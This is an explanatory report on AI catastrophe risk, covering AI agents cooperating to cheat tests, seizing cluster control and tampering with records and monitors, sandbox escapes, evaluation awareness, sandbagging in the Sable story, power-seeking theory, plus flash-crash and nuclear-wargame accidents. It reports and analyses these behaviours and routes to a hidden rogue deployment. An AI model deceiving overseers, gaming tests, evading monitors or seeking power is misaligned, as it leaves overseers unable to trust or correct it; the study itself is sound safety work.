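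On 19 July, other agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, which might have let them launch agents of their own. Platformer notes that OpenAI has published little about what happened next. Patel argued that the public evidence does not rule out a lasting rogue deployment, but doubted that there was one. Cotra points out that once these agents had control, they were so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff quickly shut them down.

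Evidence on whether AI agents would be willing to run such an operation is mixed. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. However, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In the AI Security Institute's tests of whether models would sabotage research, Claude Mythos Preview continued with sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and its outputs were more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either, so willingness to sabotage does not rise with every new model.

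Such tests are becoming harder to interpret because models often recognise them. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it examined the model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32 to 36 percent. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audits make it look safer than it is.

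### Whether people would notice

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning, or both.

METR tested this kind of monitoring by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks and act as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. A human saboteur can keep such notes private, but in early 2026 the companies' best models could not carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

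This protection is getting weaker. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) used 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI might erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best for any model was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

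AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it succeeded in about 16 percent of all runs. The Mythos 5.2 model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

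A hidden operation would have to avoid notice for months. If, for illustration, each risky action had an independent 45 percent chance of going unnoticed, ten in a row would all go unnoticed about once in 3,000 tries. But an operation that weakened the monitor would improve its odds on every later action, which is why Cotra puts that stage so early.

OpenAI's agents have already tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of work inside the company, 凤凰网 reports. Their reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with it. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that better underlying models can do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning can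 give them more control over what they write. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

People might also see evidence of a rogue deployment without recognising it. Cotra expects the traces to be mixed in with the work of a huge number of legitimate agents, which also make odd mistakes. An investigator who found a contradiction in an AI-written analysis would probably blame ordinary sloppiness.

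Patel used to think that an AI conspiracy would collapse quickly, because people could read every agent's reasoning and a single informer could expose it. In July, however, no agent is known to have told a human. Patel now suspects that copies of the same model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so a thousand copies are little more of a check than one. Independently built models might be more likely to report each other, but Cotra doubts that openly available ones would be capable enough to keep the leading models in check.

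### How much of the research AI already does

A rogue deployment would gain more from its developer's next model than from more copies of the current one. Cotra notes that companies finish training new models every few weeks, and suggests that rogue agents could try to recruit each one or tamper with its training so that it favours them.

Something like the invitation happened in July. The agents active on 19 July, which ran on a different internal model, used the first group's messages to replace the programs in their test with easier ones, which the first group had tried and failed to do. They needed no loyalty to the first group, because the messages were useful to them. A new model with an unrelated task would have much less reason to join in. Interfering with a model's training would take deeper access, and the July attack includes no example of it.

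How quickly this could happen depends partly on how much of the company's work AI does. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also states the company's aim to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

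Success rates varied widely by task. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Checking training runs is also one of the jobs in which a compromised agent could do the most harm, because people would rely on it to report problems with the next model.

None of this means that AI can replace the researchers. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 standard workdays for every human workday, but this measures running time, not discoveries (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested discovery directly by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The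 models had never seen the published method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?: Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of its gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

The Epoch result makes a very fast takeover less likely, but the route Cotra describes remains possible, because hidden agents would not have to invent better training methods as long as the company's human researchers kept doing so. Cotra accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment, but thinks the deployment might wait. The result may also soon be out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

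For now, people at OpenAI set the research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A hidden operation could influence those decisions by distorting the information that AI agents supply, but people would still make them.

### From the company to governments

Cotra expects governments and armed forces, like companies, to adopt the leading models because their rivals will. A country might need AI strategists, AI-controlled drones and factory robots to keep up. If copies of one model ran all of these, they would all share any flaw in its goals. The hidden operation would not need to hack into weapons systems, because people would already have connected the model to them.

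This part of the argument is conjecture, and no experiment comes close to testing it. For the scenario to happen, governments would have to rely on one or two companies' models without effective checks of their own. The copies working for governments would have to act together with the hidden agents at the company, despite having different tasks and different people watching them. The company would have to miss the operation, perhaps for years, through every new security system, outside audit and change of staff. Cotra's own estimates of when AI will outperform human experts across the board cover a wide range of dates, so nobody can say how long the concealment would have to last.

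### What the July agents lacked

The July agents were trying to fool a scorer and hardly thought about people, which Cotra calls one of the most comforting things about the attack. They did not seem to plan even a step or two ahead for what people might do. A hidden operation run by agents that behaved this way would probably be discovered soon.

Cotra thinks this happened because of what the agents happened to have read. If the paper on their test had said that people read the transcripts, as METR's staff do in METR's own tests, the agents might have put the same effort into fooling people. The same models give users advice about their relationships, so they know a fair amount about how people think. Cotra's explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it by repeating the test with a different paper, because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved.

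The agents also had no lasting aim in common. They were trying to pass a test, and they helped one another because most of them were stuck on similar tasks. A takeover would require agents to keep working together for months or years after the test ended. Cotra answers that a rogue deployment would change over time. Its agents would have no deadline and no budget, and the groups best at keeping themselves going would be the ones that lasted. An operation that began as a way to cheat could turn into one that mainly preserved and enlarged itself.

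There is some support for this from July, when agents worked to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group, though they had no particular plan for it. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of instrumental goal. But gathering tools for a project of a few days is far from seeking control of a company, and nobody has observed the change that Cotra describes. Without that change, a rogue deployment might do little more than waste the company's money, with hidden agents looking for ways to cheat in a test that had already ended.

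## The 2010 flash crash and accidents among fast automated systems

Cotra's scenario depends on agents that share an aim and hide it, but an accident can also arise from many systems that each do roughly what their owners want. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, an event known as the flash crash. Ordinary computer programs following fixed rules did most of the trading, and none was designed to bring the market down.

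### How the crash unfolded

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written jointly by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Share prices had already fallen by more than 4 percent that day, amid worries about Greek debt, when a large investment fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, and the fund was selling them to protect itself in case its shares fell further. The regulators did not name the fund, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney (2010), the firm replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt anything.

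The fund used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished the sale in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours.

The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Once these programs had bought more than they were set to hold, they sold, often to each other. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

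A simplified calculation shows how this feedback works. Let B be everyone else's trading in a minute, s the program's sales, and k the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within that minute. The program's sales in the next minute are then

s′ = 0.09 × (B + ks).

If each contract changes hands once, the program's sales settle at about 10 percent of B, and if each changes hands five times, at about 16 percent. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, sales grow every minute without limit. The rule stops working as a cap on the program's share of the market when the program's own sales generate most of the trading.

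The E-mini fell 3 percent in four minutes and then another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price rose, even though the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes.

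Trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so strangely, which left few real offers in the market. Some orders were therefore filled at placeholder prices, which dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in a few large companies sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades, which the exchanges later cancelled, took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m.

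People still disagree about the cause. The Chicago exchange pointed out that the fund made less than 9 percent of the trades while it was selling, and that more than half of its sales came while the price was recovering. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared records of individual trades on 6 May with those of the three days before, and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. So they probably did not set off the crash by panicking, though their usual trading did not stop it either. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel in order to push prices down. He later pleaded guilty, but his order-placing program had been off for about a minute when the steepest fall began, so he is hard to treat as the main cause. If he did contribute, the crash began partly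 as misuse, but he was trying to make money from small price movements and did not need a crash.

### Normal accidents and their critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow had described this kind of failure in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that some systems will occasionally fail badly however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common. Such systems combine two properties. The first is complex interaction, which means that the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes seldom become disasters. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts interact.

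Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut and misjudged how much water was in the reactor. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The flash crash fits the theory well. The fund's selling rule, the traders' limits on what they held, the automatic pauses and the placeholder prices were each defensible, but hardly anyone had considered them together. Perrow also warned that safety devices add new interactions. After the crash, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 these pauses halted trading nearly 1,300 times, and some of the halts made it harder for traders to value funds that held the affected shares.

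A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which seemed both complex and tightly coupled but had few serious accidents. They attributed these safety records to constant training, overlapping checks, prompt reporting of small mistakes, and giving authority to whoever is closest to the problem. For example, even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

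The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and other critics of this work on "high-reliability organisations" replied that a carrier can wave off a plane and controllers can keep flights on the ground, so these systems have more slack than Perrow's examples. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected to find a high-reliability organisation, but found a run of near misses that Perrow's theory explained better. There is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, though, so Perrow's theory is much easier to apply to past accidents than to use for prediction.

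The dispute matters less than it first seems for fast automated systems, because the Berkeley group's methods rely on experienced people who notice trouble and have time to act. Nobody could have worked out what was wrong with the E-mini market in the 15 seconds before trading paused.

### Why the market recovered

The pause was automatic, and it broke the loop between the selling program and the volume of trading. It also gave time to buyers outside the loop, who could see that the companies had the same factories and customers as half an hour earlier. Because trades are records, the exchanges could also cancel the worst ones.

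Even a small fault can be ruinous if trading is not paused and the trades are not cancelled. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held old code that the firm had stopped using years before. On 1 August the update set off this code, and the server sent out millions of unwanted orders. Staff needed about 45 minutes to stop it, most of the trades stood, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

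Money lost in a crash can be replaced, but a similar interaction between military systems could start a war. Suppose two hostile states each have automated systems that monitor the other's forces and recommend or order a higher state of alert. If one side raises its alert because of a false reading, the other side sees what looks like preparation for an attack and raises its own alert. The first side then has real activity to respond to. Both systems are working as their builders intended, which is to keep their side from being caught unprepared. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no equivalent authority can halt both states' systems, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The resulting war would be a catastrophe, whether or not it could cause human extinction.

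### False alarms and simulated crises

A false reading of this kind occurred on 26 September 1983. The Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not much trust the new system. He later said he had been only about 50 percent sure.

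Historians disagree about how close this came to war, since Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But he drew on knowledge of how a sensible enemy would attack, which the satellites' software did not have. A program built to report every warning that met its technical criteria would have reported this one.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, and the program sometimes replaced a move with a more aggressive one. Only the player whose move was replaced knew about the accident. Such accidents happened in 86 percent of the games.

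Two of the three moves to all-out nuclear war were accidents of this kind. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and the program changed both to total war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's choices, an easy mistake for anyone who reads only the list of moves, which is all an opponent sees. The models could also make eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to surrender, but never made any. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

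Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, but this does not mean that models generally favour nuclear war. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI gave eight models 151 written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). In answers about crises, the models chose nuclear use under 2 percent of the time and nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model. Part of the difference arises because a game of 20 turns gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, and a single use is enough for the game to count. Payne's models also faced an opponent that kept escalating, and some had a deadline after which they would lose.

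Neither experiment included human players, so they can't show that models are more warlike than people. Jensen and colleagues' most useful result may be how inconsistent the models were. They asked every question five times, and on questions about crises, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An adviser who consults such a model once can't tell whether it would answer differently the next time.

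### The strike on a school in Minab

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The protection this gives depends on how people use a machine's recommendations, and a case from conventional war gives some reason for doubt. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, most of them children.

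The headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) overstates the article's evidence. The article relays a Bloomberg investigation, based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, that listed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts as factors, along with too much reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the military's AI targeting system, had recommended the site, but the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

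All of these statements could be true, because software can work correctly on old data and a person can approve the result without checking it. Erfan writes that the military relied on its AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. Approval can more easily become a formality when recommendations arrive faster. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not published its findings by late October, so AI's part in the strike remained unresolved.

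If the forces involved believed they were hitting a military site, the strike was an accident in the sense used here, though that would not excuse it. The UN mission found grounds to believe it was a war crime. The American regional command has since tightened its procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second system helps only if it can catch what the first one missed, which it can't do if both rely on the same old images.

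### Teams of AI agents

Modern AI agents can discuss what is happening to a market, which the programs of 2010 could not do. OpenAI's test agents did a great deal of harm by cooperating well. Two studies from late 2026 found that groups of agents can also fail at tasks that a single agent handles better.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose what to give up. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight others. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single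 agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, are therefore little help in predicting what a team will do on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, and when they found that it would miss sick patients, they more often treated this as someone else's problem. After the researchers accounted for differences in testing and in finding and fixing harm, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. This explanation fit the news task less well.

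Group chat, mutual review and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of them, with permission to change any agent's work. This differs a little from the carrier deck, where everybody can call a halt, but sailors have trained for that and the agents had only a line in their instructions.

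*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with groups of agents that worked for different people and had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. On the computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result even when they could send messages, while the single agent achieved 64 percent. Larger groups did worse, partly because many agents never acted. In the clinic, when the Opus 5 team failed to book an urgent patient in time, some agent usually had all the facts about that patient.

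In another task, agents placed a shared order or booking. The agent that completed it had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but often went ahead before the message reached its working context. When a rule blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45 percent when the researchers reran them without it. Like the exchange's five-second halt, the rule made a program wait. Better instructions also brought the clinic teams above the single agent, so having many agents does not make these failures unavoidable. The experiments measured how well groups did their work, not how much harm they caused.

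AI agents can also interfere with each other by making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning avoided the less crowded road, while people took it. Groups that mixed people and agents had lower costs overall than groups of agents alone. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to split between two services. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, though individual agents chose each service about as often in both cases. If rival companies or armies use copies of a few models, their systems could make the same mistake at the same time, as the trading programs did when they all tried to sell.

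Paliskara and colleagues note that a team lead is not always available in systems that arise on their own. A company can appoint one for its own agents, but two armies would have to agree on one before a crisis and let the lead overrule their own systems.

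## Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario of extinction by a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fear an AI that is extremely good at reaching its goals but has the wrong ones, unlike the teams of agents in those experiments, which failed because they did their work badly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth even though its builders did not want that. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president.

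Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally, but it leaves out a condition. According to *Book Review*, posted on LessWrong, the claim covers a superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. The reviewer agrees with the claim after adding "probably" before "dies". MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate statement of the same case, allows that safe methods probably exist in principle, but suggests that finding them could take several generations of researchers.

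### The four premises

1. Training does not let developers choose a system's goals.
2. A sufficiently capable system with other goals would seek resources and resist correction.
3. People would lose the contest that followed.
4. There is no second try.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers events towards that outcome and finds a way around obstacles. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, the AI need not have feelings or human-style desires. The chess program Stockfish wants to win in this sense.

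Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the first premise with an AI trained to paint a barn red. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page on the book's website, they suggest that it might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and probably a mixture of many such things. All of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI was much cleverer and had more control over its surroundings. They add that evolution "trained" people to have as many descendants as possible, yet few people donate to sperm banks.

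The second premise does not require the AI to hate anyone. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, MIRI argues, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is a person who wants to switch the AI off or give it a new goal. People also use land, energy and materials that the AI could use, and they might build a competing superintelligence. Even an AI that did not regard people as a threat might kill them as a side effect, because the heat and waste from its rapidly growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

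On the third premise, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, and so would do about 200 years of thinking in a week. The fourth premise follows from the other three, because if the first failure kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake.

### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book tells a story of how this might happen. A company called Galvanic has just trained Sable, an AI with a long-term memory that performs better the more machines it runs on. Sable does most of its reasoning in strings of 16,384 numbers instead of words. Galvanic gives it a large set of mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when the book appeared, and runs it on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds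 It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a 40-minute video version, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think all of Sable's strings if each meant as much as one English word.

Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and has added several safeguards, all of which worked on earlier models. But during the long run, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the safeguard meant to raise an alarm does nothing. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it on its answers the next day, so it repeats the thoughts it wants its later versions to have. The training will then strengthen those thoughts along with the mathematics. Sable solves some of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because that would attract too much attention.

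Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic and replace the weights of a smaller model that the company is making from it. They also build specialised AIs that follow orders, including one for biomedicine. The rest of the plot, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies another semi outsider* outlines it, moves from fraud and theft to biological laboratories and a slow worldwide disease that causes cancers. Only Sable can treat them, and only partly. Desperate institutions give it more and more computing power, which it uses to develop robots that can replace human workers. In the end it makes itself far more intelligent and consumes the Earth. (RAND has studied separately whether an AI could physically kill everyone.)

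Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the story "isn't a prediction". They admit that each turn may look plausible while the whole sequence is very unlikely. If each of 20 turns has a 70 percent chance, the chance of all 20 happening is below one in a thousand. But they claim that the ending is easier to foresee than the route, because many routes lead to it. Similarly, someone playing against the chess program Stockfish can safely predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

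This is a fair answer to objections about a particular turn in the plot. But the routes all depend on the same premises, so if training can give an AI goals that leave room for people, they all fail together. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering parables and a long piece of fiction where readers would expect evidence. The story of Sable can't supply that evidence, however many endings it rules out.

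The story does answer one narrower objection, that only an almost godlike AI could be so dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept Sable not far beyond human ability for most of the plot, as they explain in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*. AI in Context went further in its video, where Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights, much as a stronger version of today's models might.

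### Whether training produces the wrong goals

Much of the case for the first premise is a counting argument. Many different goals would produce good behaviour in training, and most possible goals would be very bad for people if a superintelligence pursued them. MIRI compares this to a lottery in which most tickets lose.

Critics answer that training does not choose at random among the solutions that fit its data. For any set of labelled photographs, vastly more mathematical functions label those photographs correctly but fail on new ones than label both correctly. If training chose among these functions at random, a trained network would almost certainly fail on new photographs, but networks usually do well on new photographs of a similar kind. Training therefore favours some solutions over others, and Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think it favours the dangerous ones.

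Some critics also think that selective breeding is a better comparison for AI training than evolution. Breeders start with an animal they know, change it in small steps and keep the friendly ones. AI developers have even more control, since they choose the training examples. However, no breed of dog has ever become more intelligent than its breeders, so the comparison may not hold for a superintelligence. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chatbot's friendliness as a balance between many internal forces. They expect the balance to shift when the AI becomes more intelligent or starts to change its own environment, just as people's diets changed once they could make junk food.

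The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the resulting goals would be bad enough. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that an AI which valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but threaten nobody. He also discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that language models understand what people want too well to make such crude mistakes.

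The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face casts some doubt on this conclusion. The agent that cited "huge ethical risks" during the attack still carried on with the break-in. Claude Mythos 5 also carried on in the British government's test after writing that the consequences were real. Both models understood the moral problem well enough to describe it. MIRI had argued more generally that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values.

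These incidents bear more directly on the first premise than on the others. Developers had trained the models to be honest and harmless, or at least to do tasks properly, and got agents that cheated, broke into companies and deceived people. But the agents were trying to pass tests, a goal close to what training had rewarded, as "go right" was for the CoinRun agent. This is very different from the strange collection of drives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In Anthropic's simulations, its newer models also did severe harm less often than Mythos 5, so developers can improve the behaviour. Nobody knows whether this changes the underlying goals or only how the models act in situations like those in training.

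### An AI that cares about people a little

If training gets an AI's goals mostly wrong but leaves it with a little concern for people, that concern might be enough to save them. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly nice"?* includes the observation that people care a little about what cows want, and that they kill cows to achieve other goals but not for arbitrarily small gains. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the whole solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving that light to people.

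In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that niceness is not a single scale. An AI that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time may do so for reasons unrelated to wanting people to flourish. Its preferences could also be slightly human-like without involving living humans. For example, it might enjoy friendly conversation and create better conversation partners than humans.

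Timing also makes sparing people a larger sacrifice for an AI than it looks. An AI would start its industry on Earth, where the factories are, and protecting people would slow it down just when it was growing fastest. But an AI that cared even slightly about people could use a small share of its resources to keep some of them alive in a protected place. The argument about slight concern therefore weakens the claim that everyone would die, but it is less reassuring about existential catastrophe in general, because people who survived only because an AI chose to spare them would still have lost control of their future.

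### The theorem about power-seeking

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the second premise in words. Turner, Smith and colleagues stated part of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they presented at a conference in 2021.

In a toy example, a robot can either let someone switch it off for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. A goal assigns the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes, and the robot always chooses the outcome with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Being off gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. So three quarters of the possible goals lead the robot to stay on, though none of them gives any special value to survival. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99 percent.

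Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, it is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over possible goals, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2. A hallway that leads to all three rooms has a power of 3/4, because that is the average size of the largest of three such numbers.

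The general result compares two choices. Suppose that everything the agent could do after the second choice has a counterpart among the things it could do after the first, and that the agent can reach the states that follow each choice only by making that choice. Then for any list of rewards, at least as many reshufflings of the list favour the first choice as favour the second. Turner and colleagues apply a related result to Pac-Man. Under most reward functions, it is best not to die immediately, because a living player can reach many more end states. This holds even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

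The theorem doesn't simply restate the definition of power. In one small environment in the paper, the move that leads to more power is the best one for only a third of randomly drawn goals. The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent acts perfectly for its goal.
- The available options have the right symmetry, so that one set contains a copy of the other.
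- Every reshuffling of the rewards counts equally.

Real tasks rarely meet the first two conditions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their results do not mathematically "prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the second condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that similar tendencies hold for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes, including rules that do not always make the best choice.

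The last condition matters most. Developers choose rewards deliberately, and they try to make a system accept being switched off. Suppose training makes "off" the favourite outcome of nine robots in ten whenever an operator asks for it. Staying on would still be better under 18 of the 24 possible goals, but only one trained robot in ten would resist.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad had criticised the theorem, and his 2026 paper develops the criticism. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. The argument for extinction needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. As an example, Thorstad says that money would help him with many of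 his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

The theorem supports the first claim and, for agents that choose well, something like the second. It mainly concerns agents that avoid being switched off, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. Their definition of seeking power also covers an agent that stays on to save whales.

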